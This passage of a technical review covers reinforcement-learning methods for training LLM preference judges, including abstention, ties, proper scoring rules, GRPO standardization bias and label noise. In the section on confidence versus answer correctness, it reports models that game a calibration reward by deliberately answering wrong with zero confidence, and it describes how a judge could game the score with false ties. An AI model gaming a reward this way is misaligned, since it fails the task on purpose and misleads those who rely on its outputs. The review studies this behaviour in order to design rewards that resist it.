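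Pan and colleagues' own method adds 1 − 2c to the advantage of each abstention after standardization, where c is the share of the group's attempted answers that were right. In a single training run on 656 questions, this beat the fixed payoff on 17 of 31 test sets. The adjustment wouldn't help a judge whose rollouts are scored against single votes. If every attempted verdict is A, c is 1 or 0 depending on the vote. On a pair where 55% of voters prefer A, the adjustment then averages −0.1, which discourages abstaining even more.

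Dropping standardization restores the threshold, but the judge can still get stuck abstaining on every pair. Early in training, it may match only 58% of labels on every kind of pair, so with t = 0.6 it can earn more by always abstaining. Once all its rollouts abstain, their rewards are identical and GRPO has nothing to reinforce, so the judge never becomes accurate enough to earn more by giving verdicts. GRPO's penalty for moving away from the original model might make it give verdicts again, but *Abstention as an Action* calculates that the penalty strength would have to be about 0.26 in one case with eight rollouts, while realistic values are 0.01 or less. Developers could start with a low t and raise it as the judge improves. *Abstention as an Action* instead recommends that the model always answer and state its confidence, so that developers can apply the threshold afterwards.

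These predictions for judges remain untested, as no one appears to have published a pairwise judge trained by reinforcement learning with an abstention payoff. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) lists six reinforcement-learning methods that teach models to abstain or ask for information, but all six rely on verifiable answers or objectively missing premises. Its own experiments concern whether the evidence is sufficient for a judgment, which is closer to judging but doesn't involve comparing two responses.

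### How judges use a tie option without training

There is more evidence on judges whose prompts allow ties. In *GenArena*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model pairs of edited images, some of which people had marked as ties.

| Human judgment | Judge chose A | Judge chose B | Judge called a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better | 55.8% | 6.2% | 37.9% |
| B better | 6.8% | 54.0% | 39.2% |
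| Tie | 17.8% | 16.8% | 65.4% |

On pairs with a clear human winner, the judge called a tie nearly 40% of the time when ties were allowed. Its accuracy was 54.9%, compared with 83.9% when it had to choose. Li and colleagues call this laziness bias and conclude that judges should have to pick a winner.

The comparison penalizes ties by counting each one as an error when the human label names a winner. When the judge chose a winner on these pairs, it was right about 89% of the time. If its other verdicts stayed the same under forced choice, it must have been right on about 75% of the pairs it had called ties. Those pairs were therefore harder, but the judge still did better than chance on them. Whether it should have called them ties depends on the reward for a tie. With t = 0.6, it should have named a winner, and with t = 0.8 it was right not to. The prompt gave no value for t, and nobody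 had trained the judge to use one.

Other models hardly use the tie option. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs of chat responses with ties allowed, and it called a tie on only 3.9%. The two experiments differ in model, prompt and type of content, so the gap in tie rates can't be attributed to any one of these. But the gap shows that an untrained judge's tie rate is a poor measure of how many pairs are close. Similarly, the off-the-shelf judge that Zhang and colleagues tested on MultiPref named a winner about as often when annotators disagreed as when they agreed.

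GenArena forbids the judge from calling a tie and asks it to compare each pair twice, with the images in opposite orders. If the judge picks the same image both times, that image wins. Otherwise, the system records a tie. This prevents the judge from calling a tie to avoid a hard choice, but it measures the judge's sensitivity to order rather than how close the pair is. A judge that is falsely certain about a 55–45 pair will pick the same image in both orders, so the system will record a clear win.

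### Ties between separate scores

Some judges score each response separately, and a tie occurs when the two scores are equal. In *IRPM*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter judge of this kind on HelpSteer3-Preference, using a scale from 0 to 10. It gave equal scores to 8.2% of test pairs on average, ranging from 5.0% on RewardBench to 11.3% on pairs that real users had voted on. Averaging two sampled scores per response reduced the tie rate to 2.3%, and averaging eight reduced it to 0.47%.

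Most of these ties thus came from a coarse scale, not from a judgment that the responses were equal. In a more extreme case, Landesberg found that GPT-5 used only about 20 different values on a scale from 0 to 100, and its separate scores tied on 59.8% of the 7,000 pairs. The reference scores favoured one response in 3,662 of those ties. When GPT-5 compared these responses directly, it named a winner 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases.

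Song and colleagues suggest that the few ties left after averaging eight scores are probably the genuinely ambiguous pairs. Some may be, but exact equality is a poor test of closeness. If two responses average 7.1 and 7.2, the second wins, although the difference may be due to chance. To get meaningful ties, a developer could declare one whenever the averages differ by less than some margin, chosen by comparison with human votes.

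Conventional reward models can learn from ties directly. Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *SoliReward*, use the Bradley-Terry loss for videos and give tied pairs a target of one half. If g is the gap between the two scores, a tied pair contributes

Loss = −½ log σ(g) − ½ log σ(−g)

which is lowest at g = 0. Without tied pairs, the model has no reason to give two good videos similar scores, and it may give one of them an extreme score because of some superficial feature. A video generator trained on those scores would learn to produce that feature.

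Lian and colleagues asked annotators to pass or fail individual videos, then treated any two passes as a tie, meaning only that both videos were acceptable. They did not treat two failures as a tie, because one failed video can be much worse than another. Adding ties raised the reward model's accuracy only slightly, from 77.6% to 78.3%. But a video generator trained with the resulting model scored 0.900 on a test of how realistic people look, up from 0.869, and 0.330 on motion quality, up from 0.172. Tied pairs can therefore improve a reward model in ways that its accuracy doesn't measure.

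Another approach, proposed by Rao and Kupper in 1967, gives ties their own probability, so unlike a target of one half, it can predict how many annotators will call a tie. It amounts to the ordered likelihood of Afsharrad and colleagues with only three levels, and it has the same trouble with pairs that divide people into two camps.

### Abstaining after training

Developers can also leave the training alone and decide afterwards which verdicts to accept. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, do this with a guarantee on the error rate. The method has three steps:

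1. The judge compares the responses in both orders, and the system averages the two probabilities it gives to response A.
2. The system measures how close this average is to one half, using entropy, and treats the closest pairs as the most uncertain.
3. On a calibration set with human labels, the system finds the most permissive uncertainty limit that still meets an error condition. It then accepts new verdicts within that limit and abstains on the rest.

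For a target error rate α, each accepted calibration verdict adds 1 − α to a running total if it is wrong and subtracts α if it is right. The total must be −1 or lower, so with α = 10% and 100 accepted verdicts, at most nine can be wrong. The limit is nine rather than ten to allow for an error on the next, unseen pair. If calibration pairs and new pairs come from the same source, the expected error rate among accepted verdicts is then at most α.

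Badshah and colleagues tested four Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on three benchmarks, leaving out human ties. Without abstention, the models' error rates ranged from 12.0% to 26.9%. With a 10% target, the error rates were between 9.7% and 9.9%. The share of pairs on which the judge still gave a verdict varied much more:

| Benchmark | 7-billion-parameter Qwen | 32-billion-parameter Qwen | 70-billion-parameter Llama |
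|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 24.6% | 50.2% | 54.3% |
| RewardBench | 59.4% | 98.3% | 93.5% |
| Chatbot Arena | 43.0% | 55.1% | 58.3% |

Calibration mattered because, without it, between 18.4% and 25.1% of the MT-Bench verdicts in which the judge had at least 90% confidence were wrong. Stricter error targets reduce the number of verdicts, and at a 5% target the Llama judge gave one on only 7.2% of MT-Bench pairs.

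This is enough when developers can skip pairs or send them to people, as they often can when comparing finished models. It is less suitable for a judge that rewards another model during training, because that model's responses change as it learns. Once they stop resembling the calibration set, the guarantee no longer applies. The guarantee also covers only the average error rate over all accepted pairs, so the rate on one type of question may be well above 10%.

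SCOPE also depends on the judge still being more certain about some pairs than others after training. Suppose a binary verdict reward has made a judge equally certain about every pair, and 20% of its verdicts are wrong. No limit on uncertainty can then separate the good verdicts from the bad ones, and a 10% error target forces the judge to abstain on everything. The tested models were general-purpose and answered without written reasoning. A reasoning judge usually settles on a verdict before it writes the final letter, so the probability of that letter may reveal little about its uncertainty. Developers could instead use the share of rollouts that choose A, but only if training hasn't pushed that share to 0 or 1.

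The calibration labels determine which errors the guarantee covers. With single votes as labels, even the best verdict on a 55–45 pair is wrong 45% of the time, which favors skipping such pairs. With majority labels, the majority's choice always counts as right, so the system may accept a verdict on the same pair as if everyone agreed. In both cases, an error that annotators share can count as correct. A judge that prefers the Sieve of Eratosthenes response, as most annotators do, could meet the 10% target while being wrong on every question of that kind.

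## Judges trained to report how annotators would split

A judge can also reason about a contested pair as before but report the probability that a randomly chosen annotator would prefer response A. If response A is the short answer about necklaces and 55% of annotators prefer it, the judge should ideally report 0.55. Developers can then convert the probability into a verdict or an abstention.

Training such a judge requires a reward for stating p, but developers don't know p and usually have only one vote per pair. Proper scoring rules solve this problem. The best known is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. A forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain sees only whether it rains, but over many days, forecasters get the best Brier score by stating the true chance.

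### Why one vote per pair can be enough

Let s be the stated probability that an annotator prefers A, and let y be 1 if the sampled annotator does prefer A and 0 if not. The Brier reward is

R = 1 − (s − y)²

The vote is for A with probability p, so the expected reward is

E[R] = p[1 − (1 − s)²] + (1 − p)[1 − s²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (s − p)²

The judge controls only the last term, which is zero when s = p and negative otherwise. On a 70–30 pair, the average reward is 0.79 for stating 0.7, 0.75 for stating 0.5 and 0.70 for stating 1. A right-or-wrong reward is linear in the judge's behaviour and so pushes the judge to one extreme, but the squared term makes this reward highest at the true split.

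A judge can't earn the same amount by varying its answers. If it states 1 in 70% of its rollouts and 0 in the rest, its statements average to the correct value of 0.7, but it earns only 0.58. The expected reward falls by the variance of the statements, so the judge earns the most by stating 0.7 every time.

The logarithmic reward is log s if the vote is for A and log(1 − s) if it is for B. Its average is also highest at s = p, but it penalizes false certainty far more than the Brier reward does. On the 70–30 pair, a judge that states 0.99 falls 0.084 short of the best possible average Brier reward, about twice the 0.040 it would lose by stating 0.5. Under the logarithmic reward, the losses are 0.778 and 0.082, a ratio of more than nine. If a judge stated exactly 1 and the vote was for B, the reward would be negative infinity, so developers clip the stated values just short of 0 and 1.

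As with other training on single votes, both results hold only if the judge doesn't memorize individual pairs. And if most annotators are wrong about a pair, reporting their split accurately doesn't correct the error.

### A judge trained on 50,000 single votes

Li and colleagues tested both rewards in *Judging with Confidence*. They trained Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B on pairs of responses from 11 open language models. Gemini 2.5 Flash supplied all the votes in the training and main test sets, taking on a randomly drawn persona for each vote, such as a safety advocate or a champion of concise writing. The "everyday user" persona was four times as likely to be drawn as each of the six specialists, so it cast about 40% of the votes.

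Each training method used 50,000 votes. For reinforcement learning, the team collected one vote on each of 50,000 pairs and made a single pass with GRPO, using 32 rollouts per pair. For supervised training, it collected ten votes on each of 5,000 pairs and taught the model to write the vote share as text. Both data sets included every pair in both orders. The test set had another 1,000 pairs with ten votes each.

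In the table, squared error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the share of the ten votes. Agreement is how often the judge sides with the majority. Calibration error is the gap between the judge's confidence and its accuracy, measured within bins of verdicts with similar confidence and averaged across the bins.

| Method | Gemma: squared error | Agreement | Calibration error | Qwen: squared error | Agreement | Calibration error |
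|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, stated after reasoning | 0.107 | 78.9% | 0.087 | 0.157 | 72.4% | 0.169 |
| Untrained, share of 30 sampled verdicts | 0.122 | 79.2% | 0.137 | 0.184 | 72.5% | 0.208 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.084 | 80.7% | 0.083 | 0.117 | 74.0% | 0.153 |
| Supervised, ten votes per pair | 0.097 | 83.1% | 0.097 | 0.114 | 82.6% | 0.134 |
| Brier reward, one vote per pair | 0.076 | 87.1% | 0.088 | 0.089 | 85.8% | 0.102 |
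| Logarithmic reward, one vote per pair | 0.093 | 85.5% | 0.114 | 0.119 | 82.4% | 0.147 |

The Brier reward gave the lowest squared error and the highest agreement with both models, but the error is still large. A squared error of 0.076 means a typical miss of about 28 percentage points, and sampling noise in the ten votes can explain at most 0.025 of the 0.076.

Temperature scaling, the method that needs the least compute, leaves the model unchanged and divides its logits for the letters A and B by one constant fitted on held-out pairs. On Gemma, its squared error is only slightly higher than the Brier-trained judge's, and its calibration error is lower, at 0.0827 against 0.0879. Even the untrained Gemma model's calibration error, 0.0869, is lower than the Brier-trained judge's.

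Only the squared error tests what the scoring rule rewards, though. Calibration error is a poor test here because Li and colleagues calculated it against the majority label and skipped tied pairs. A judge that states 0.7 on every 70–30 pair reports the split perfectly, but it has a calibration error of 0.3 because its confidence is 70% and its choice matches the majority label 100% of the time.

Li and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning on single votes uses annotations more efficiently than supervised training on vote shares. Their comparison changes both the method and the data, but an additional run helps separate the two effects. Qwen trained with the Brier reward on the 5,000 pairs with ten votes each did better than the untrained model but worse than the judge trained on 50,000 pairs with one vote each. Much of the advantage therefore comes from training on ten times as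 many pairs.

Training also made the judges less sensitive to the order of the responses. The Brier-trained Qwen judge reached the same verdict in both orders on 90.1% of pairs, compared with 64.0% for the untrained model after reasoning. For Gemma, the figures were 89.3% and 80.9%. Showing every pair in both orders doesn't fully explain the improvement, since the supervised Gemma judge that wrote out its reasoning also saw both orders but gave the same verdict on only 78.0% of pairs.

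There is less evidence from human votes. On PandaLM, a set of about 1,000 comparisons with three human annotators each, the Brier-trained judges agreed with the majority on 73.2% (Gemma) and 73.0% (Qwen), against 66.5% for GPT-4. But Qwen had a lower F1, averaged over A, B and tie, than GPT-4 (0.556 against 0.618), probably because a judge that states a probability rarely predicts a tie. Neither measure shows whether the judges can predict how humans split. A smaller test comes closer to measuring this. On 900 prompts from Chatbot Arena, people preferred Gemma 1.0 to its successor 43.4% of the time. The closest of the fine-tuned Qwen judges estimated this rate at 36.6%, and the furthest estimate in the comparison was 74.0%. However, an average can be roughly right even when the individual probabilities are far off.

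On JudgeBench, where one response is verifiably correct, the Brier-trained judges scored 46.6% and 44.9%, compared with 50.9% for GPT-4o and 53.4% for the best specialized judge. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that learning to predict annotator splits doesn't harm performance on objective questions. They report no JudgeBench scores for their two models before training, so the results can't show whether training lowered them.

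### Confidence in an answer is a different quantity

Much of the research on stated probabilities concerns a model's confidence that its own answer is correct. *Beyond Binary Rewards* trains this with a reward called RLCR, in which the model gives an answer and a confidence q:

R = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The first term rewards correctness and the second is a Brier score. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with this reward on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs had a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 after training on correctness alone. Its accuracy was nearly the same (62.1% against 63.0%). On mathematics, the calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10. The probability that the correctness-trained model gave to the words of its answer was also poorly calibrated, with an error of 0.36.

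The meaning of a judge's confidence depends on the labels used to train it. If each label is a single person's vote and 55% of people prefer the short answer about necklaces, a well-trained judge picks the short answer with confidence 0.55, which matches the split. If each label is instead the majority vote of a large crowd, a well-trained judge should state a confidence near 1, which no longer shows how people split.

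The two quantities also differ in how a model can game them. When the model chooses the answer, a scoring rule alone rewards it for giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) observed this in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained only on the Brier or logarithmic score answered at most 0.03% of questions correctly across four datasets, including easy mathematics problems on which training for correctness gave 95.4% accuracy.

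With the Brier score, RLCR's correctness term removes the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. A bonus of the same size isn't enough for the logarithmic score, whose penalties have no limit, so a model that is less than about 65% sure of its best answer still earns more by giving a wrong one. On one set of questions with missing evidence, Tan and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 62.7% to 20.2% on the easiest third and from 21.0% to 2.0% on the hardest third.

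A judge that states the probability of a vote for A can't do this, because its answer doesn't change how the annotator voted. Li and colleagues could therefore use either scoring rule without a correctness term. The problem could return if a judge gives a verdict with a confidence and is allowed to call ties. If the annotation form had no tie option, a tie verdict with zero confidence would get a perfect calibration score. Under the correctness bonus plus logarithmic score, it would also beat an honest "A, 0.6" on a 60–40 pair. Under RLCR, the honest answer would earn 0.36 and the false tie would earn 0.

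A stated split of 0.5 can mean that people are divided or that the judge doesn't know. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and note that separating the two would require the judge to state a distribution over possible splits, which would complicate training considerably. Like a single score difference, a stated 0.5 also doesn't show whether annotators find the responses nearly equal or fall into two opposed camps. To distinguish these cases, the judge would have to give probabilities for ratings such as "much better" and "slightly better". Scoring rules for several categories exist, but the team left that experiment for later.

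### How standardization spoils a proper score

A proper scoring rule guarantees only that the average reward peaks at p. Standard GRPO does not follow the average reward, because it divides by a standard deviation that depends on the sampled vote.

Take a pair with p = 0.7 and two rollouts that state 0.65 and 0.75, equally far from the truth.

| | Vote for A (70%) | Vote for B (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
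| Brier reward for stating 0.65 | 0.8775 | 0.5775 | 0.7875 |
| Brier reward for stating 0.75 | 0.9375 | 0.4375 | 0.7875 |
| Advantage of 0.75, not standardized | +0.03 | −0.07 | 0 |
| Advantage of 0.75, standardized | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

Both statements earn the same average reward, so without standardization the judge doesn't move toward either one. A vote for B is rarer than a vote for A, but it lowers the higher statement's relative reward by more than twice as much as a vote for A raises it, and the two effects cancel. Standardization removes this difference in size, so all that matters is which statement gets the better score. The higher one does whenever the vote is for A, which happens 70% of the time. The average push toward the higher statement is therefore 2p − 1 = 0.4, the same slope toward the majority that a right-or-wrong reward has.

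The drift does not stop at some moderately exaggerated value. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, proves that dividing by the standard deviation shifts the best report away from the true probability unless the rewards are equally spread under every outcome. Subtracting the group's mean causes no such shift. The shifted target depends on what the model currently states. When the statements cluster around a value s, standardization inflates votes for A relative to votes for B by a factor of about s/(1 − s), and the target becomes

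target odds = p/(1 − p) × s/(1 − s)

A judge that correctly states 0.7 on the 70–30 pair now has a target of about 0.84. Once it states 0.84, the target rises to 0.93, and it keeps rising toward 1. The factor is the same for the logarithmic reward, so its heavy penalty for false certainty doesn't prevent this.

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows the collapse in a simulation with 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own rate of "yes" answers. A minimal model output a probability between 0.01 and 0.99 and received the logarithmic reward. Under standard GRPO, it ended at the lowest allowed probability for every category with a rate below one half and at the highest for every category above. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division.

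They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a cell, using data from real experiments. The calibration error was 0.292 with standardization and 0.036 without it. PPO and RLOO, which also don't standardize, did about as well as GRPO without standardization. The comparison somewhat overstates the harm standardization does in practice, because Bereket and Leskovec evaluated the standardized model late in training, after its validation score had begun to fall. They trained only with the logarithmic reward, but their calculated advantages for the Brier reward show the same bias.

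Accuracy was 75% for both versions in the simulation, and 67% and 68% in the gene task, so a developer who checks only whether a judge picks the majority's choice would not notice that its stated probabilities have become useless. The bias is also small while the model's statements vary widely, and grows as they converge, so a run can look sound at first.

Forecasting researchers had already dropped the division. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) argues that the division shrinks the rare, large penalties that discourage overconfidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* follows that paper, and Tan and colleagues also omit the division.

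It is unclear whether Li and colleagues did so. They cite the original GRPO, which standardizes, and don't say whether they changed it. Some of their results look like effects of standardization. Seven of ten votes favoured one description of a sea anemone, but the Brier-trained Qwen judge gave it 0.99 and the log-trained one 1.00. On an evenly split pair about treating a rash, the log-trained judge gave one response 0.00, although half the votes would then incur the maximum penalty.

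The summary scores also support this. If a judge always states 0 or 1, its calibration error and Brier score both equal its error rate against the majority label. The two scores are 0.1472 and 0.1474 for the log-trained Qwen judge, and 0.1141 and 0.1173 for the log-trained Gemma judge. They differ more for the untrained Qwen model, at 0.1693 and 0.1965. Other patterns of stated probabilities could produce the same match, and the untrained models were overconfident too (Qwen gave the anemone answer 0.95). But if the team did standardize, its results understate what a Brier or logarithmic reward can achieve.

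Averaging several votes before scoring, which protects an abstention payoff from standardization, also protects a scoring rule. With p̂ as the share of votes for A, the averaged Brier reward is

R = 1 − p̂(1 − p̂) − (s − p̂)²

The same fixed reward function, which peaks at p̂, now scores every rollout for the pair. Standardization divides their advantages by a common number, which changes the size of the step but not which stated probability earns the most. If seven of ten annotators vote for A, rollouts that state 0.65 and 0.75 both earn 0.7875, so training favors neither over the other.

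A small bias remains when votes are few. If the judge's statements lie close together, standardization keeps only whether each pair's p̂ is above or below them, so across many similar pairs the judge settles at the median vote share instead of the mean. When p = 0.7, the median is 0.8 with five votes and 0.7 with ten. With one vote it is 1, which is the collapse described above. Dropping the division avoids this bias without extra votes. If the comparison by Li and colleagues holds more widely, extra votes are better spent on new pairs.

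### Making repeated verdicts match the split

A judge could also convey the split by still giving plain verdicts but choosing A in 60% of its rollouts when 60% of annotators prefer A. The reasoning in each rollout could then argue for one side, as an individual annotator would, and the minority's reasons would appear in some rollouts.

A reward that scores each verdict separately can't train a judge to split its verdicts as annotators would, because the majority's choice always earns more. The reward has to depend on the other rollouts in the group. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) study such a reward in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. It gives each rollout twice the target share of its answer, minus the fraction of the other rollouts that gave the same answer. For a judge on a 60–40 pair, verdict A earns 1.2 minus that fraction and verdict B earns 0.8 minus it.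 The group's average reward is highest when 60% of verdicts are A.

GRPO nevertheless fails to find that point, and with two rollouts the reason is easy to see. There are three possible groups:

- If both verdicts are A, each earns 0.2. The rewards are equal, so both advantages are zero.
- If both are B, each earns −0.2, and again both advantages are zero.
- If the verdicts differ, A earns 1.2 and B earns 0.8, so A has an advantage of +0.2 and B of −0.2.

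The penalty for repetition falls on both rollouts equally, so subtracting the mean removes it. Only mixed groups change the judge, always in favour of A. Yet a mixed group is the best result for the purpose, with a total reward of 2, compared with 0.4 for two A verdicts and −0.4 for two B verdicts.

Gao and colleagues prove a general version. A rollout affects the group's reward through its own reward and through its effect on the others. The correct update counts both in full. With K rollouts, GRPO counts the effect on the others with a weight of −1/(K − 1), so it reinforces a rollout for lowering its neighbours' rewards. Larger groups reduce the error but never remove it. Their formula gives the share of A verdicts at which a judge would settle:

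| Method | 55% prefer A | 60% prefer A | 80% prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 2 rollouts | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GRPO, 4 rollouts | 65% | 80% | 100% |
| GRPO, 8 rollouts | 62% | 73% | 100% |
| Team-GRPO | 55% | 60% | 80% |

Team-GRPO, their correction, credits each rollout with the difference it makes to the whole group's reward. For this kind of reward with more than two rollouts, that amounts to multiplying the repetition penalty by a known factor (three for groups of four). No such factor works with two rollouts. The method instead gives each rollout the group's total reward, minus a baseline that doesn't depend on that rollout. It needs no further calls to a reward model.

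The team tested this on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions with the distribution of answers in many countries. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model answered as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, and the target was that country's distribution. The researchers measured the squared error between the model's answers and the survey's on 510 new questions. The error was 0.20 before training. After 200 training steps with two samples per question, it was 0.49 with GRPO and 0.08 with Team-GRPO. On 97% of the test questions, at least nine in ten of the GRPO model's answers were the same. Adding standardization to GRPO still gave an error of 0.51 with two samples. With eight samples, the error was 0.18 for GRPO and 0.08 for Team-GRPO.

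The close match between the predicted and observed collapse makes the theory convincing, but the model was answering opinion questions rather than judging. It produced a single letter without any reasoning, and its reward used survey distributions, which preference datasets lack. The lack of distributions may matter less than it seems, because this reward is linear in the target share. One randomly chosen annotator's vote could therefore replace the share without changing the average update, provided that developers don't standardize the rewards and the judge doesn't memorize the votes. Nobody appears to have tried this with a judge.

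Estimating the split from repeated verdicts also takes many rollouts. With ten rollouts on a 60–40 pair, the observed share has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, and reducing that to five points takes nearly 100 rollouts. A judge that states a probability gives its estimate in one rollout. Among the untrained models that Li and colleagues tested, sampled verdicts predicted the split less accurately than stated probabilities, even with 30 rollouts. Using 30 rollouts instead of 10 barely helped, which suggests that most of the error came from the models' biases rather than from chance.

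### Fitting vote shares without reinforcement learning

When each pair has several votes, supervised training can fit them directly. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains the probabilities a judge gives to the possible verdict words to match the share of annotators who chose each verdict. The loss has two parts. The larger is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as they separate. The smaller is cross-entropy on the most common label, which steadies training. Because a handful of votes only roughly estimates the population's split, the method also shifts each target, within a fixed distance, to wherever the loss is largest, and trains on the shifted target.

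On one set of sentence pairs with five annotators each, this reduced a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's divergence from the human distribution to 0.23, compared with 0.74 after training on the most common label alone. Accuracy differed by no more than 0.2 points. The gain was smaller on MT-Bench, where people compare chat responses and may call a tie. Divergence there fell from 3.36 before training to 0.83 after training on the most common label and 0.68 with the full method, while accuracy rose from 62.0% to 63.0% and 63.6%, respectively.

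Matching the vote shares produced nearly all the improvement on the sentence pairs but almost none on MT-Bench, where the divergence was 0.831, against 0.833 for the most common label. The shifted targets accounted for the rest of the improvement on MT-Bench. Matching vote shares probably helped so little there because MT-Bench guarantees only one vote per comparison. When a pair has a single vote, fitting its vote share is the same as fitting a hard label. Shifting such a target can move it away from certainty, so the technique probably acted as a form of label smoothing.

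Chen and colleagues name the shortage of datasets with several annotations per example as a main limitation. Another limitation is that any explanation the judge writes supports one sampled verdict, not the whole distribution. A judge that reasons before stating a probability can discuss why people would disagree, and a proper scoring rule can train it on the single votes that most datasets contain.

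## Objectives that allow for wrong labels, and the limit set by wrong majorities

A judge that predicts annotators' votes perfectly also reproduces their mistakes. Some training objectives therefore treat the recorded label as an unreliable copy of a true label and are designed to recover the true one. This approach suits questions with one right answer, such as 17 × 24, but not matters of taste, such as the necklace question.

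### Correcting the reward for flipped labels

The simplest noise model assumes that the recorded label is the true one with probability 1 − ε and its opposite with probability ε. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to adjust a loss so that, averaged over the flips, it equals the loss on true labels. Applied to a verdict reward R of 1 or 0, the adjustment gives

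R̃ = (R − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

With ε = 0.2, a match gets a reward of 0.8/0.6 = 1.33 and a miss gets −0.2/0.6 = −0.33. The right verdict matches the label 80% of the time, so its average reward is 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1. The wrong verdict matches 20% of the time, so its average reward is 0.2 × 1.33 − 0.8 × 0.33 = 0. Clean labels would give the same average rewards. Robust DPO applies the same formula to a likelihood loss.

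In standard GRPO with one label per pair, this correction has no effect, because standardization cancels any rescaling of a two-valued reward. Without standardization, the reward gap between a match and a miss grows from 1 to 1.67 on every pair, which amounts to a higher learning rate. The correction isn't needed for the judge to learn the right verdict, since that verdict already receives a higher average reward whenever ε is below one half.

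The correction changes the balance between pairs only if ε varies from pair to pair and the developer leaves out standardization. It then does the opposite of a margin weight, because it gives noisier pairs more weight. Pairs with 10% wrong labels get a weight of 1.25, and pairs with 40% wrong labels get a weight of 5. The labels on noisier pairs largely cancel one another, so the formula enlarges each update until the average pull towards the truth is as strong as with clean labels. This also enlarges the updates from wrong labels. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), which applies the correction with estimated flip rates, derives the resulting variance. For a judge that always gives the right verdict, the corrected reward has a variance of 0.44 at ε = 0.2 and 6 at ε = 0.4. That increase seems hard to justify when the uncorrected reward already favours the right verdict.

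For a judge that states probabilities, the correction does change the best answer, as it does in robust DPO. With the Brier reward and ε = 0.2, the best probability to state on an 80–20 pair moves from 0.8 to 1. Developers therefore have to know which disagreements are errors before they apply the formula.

### Faulty labels and faulty checkers

Much of the research on noisy rewards concerns faulty checkers rather than faulty labels. A program that marks mathematics answers may reject a correct answer because of how the model wrote it, but accept the same answer in another rollout. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) simulates such a checker by rejecting 20% of right answers and accepting 10% of wrong ones, with a separate draw for each rollout. Models trained with either of two corrections based on these rates solved more problems within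 eight attempts than models trained without correction, and nearly as many as models trained with clean rewards. One correction replaces the reward R with (R − 0.1)/0.7. Standardizing the advantages would cancel this change too, so the correction presumably helps only if they are left unstandardized.

Checking a judge's verdict only requires comparing one letter with another, so nearly all the errors are in the labels. A wrong label reverses the advantage of every rollout on the pair, as a minority vote does. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) show in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that if a group's advantages are reversed with probability ε, the average standardized advantage is 1 − 2ε times what it would be without reversals.

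At the same error rate, errors on individual rollouts may do more harm than errors on whole groups. If all eight rollouts in a group are right and the label is wrong, every rollout earns 0 and the model learns nothing. If a faulty checker rejects only one of the eight, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.65 for a correct answer. This happens more often as the model improves. In programming experiments by Plesner and colleagues, the final score was 0.884 with clean rewards, 0.883 with 10% errors on whole groups, and 0.863 with 10% errors on single rollouts. They ran the single-rollout version only twice, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

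### Studies disagree on how much noise is tolerable

Plesner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 374 short programming problems. With rewards reversed for up to 20% of groups, the average score late in training stayed within one point of the 0.890 reached with correct rewards. It was two points lower at 30% and fell sharply at 40% and above. The 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss could exceed one point. They redrew the errors on every pass, so a problem with reversed rewards on one pass usually had correct ones on the next.

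*Rate or Fate?* (2026) distinguishes the speed of learning from the point where it ends, and whether label errors persist affects which of these they change. Errors drawn anew each time a pair is used, at a rate below 50%, shrink the average update without changing the best verdict, so they mainly slow the judge down. Wrong labels in preference datasets are usually fixed, and these can also change the result because the judge may memorize them.

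*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tests fixed labels by replacing some correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. With up to 30% of labels wrong, test performance in most settings stayed close to performance with clean labels. The exceptions support the worry that models memorize wrong labels. A Llama model fitted wrong answers to mathematics problems nearly as fast as correct ones, and the models that fitted their training data fastest were generally the least robust.

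Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute that such training is robust to wrong labels. Earlier work had reported large gains from a mathematics dataset whose labels were supposedly all wrong. Zhu and Kang rechecked it and found that at least 16% of the labels were right. After they removed those, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the wrong labels scored 8–10% lower than one trained on clean labels, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the right format. When 10% of the labels were wrong, the score was 1.5% lower than with clean labels, and the gap grew steadily as the share of wrong labels rose.

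They also tried five modified algorithms on data with 50% wrong labels. One was Dr. GRPO, and another was a correction from the work on faulty checkers, given the true error rate. None beat standard GRPO by more than 2% on every benchmark. A correction designed for independent errors on each rollout does little when every rollout is scored against the same wrong label.

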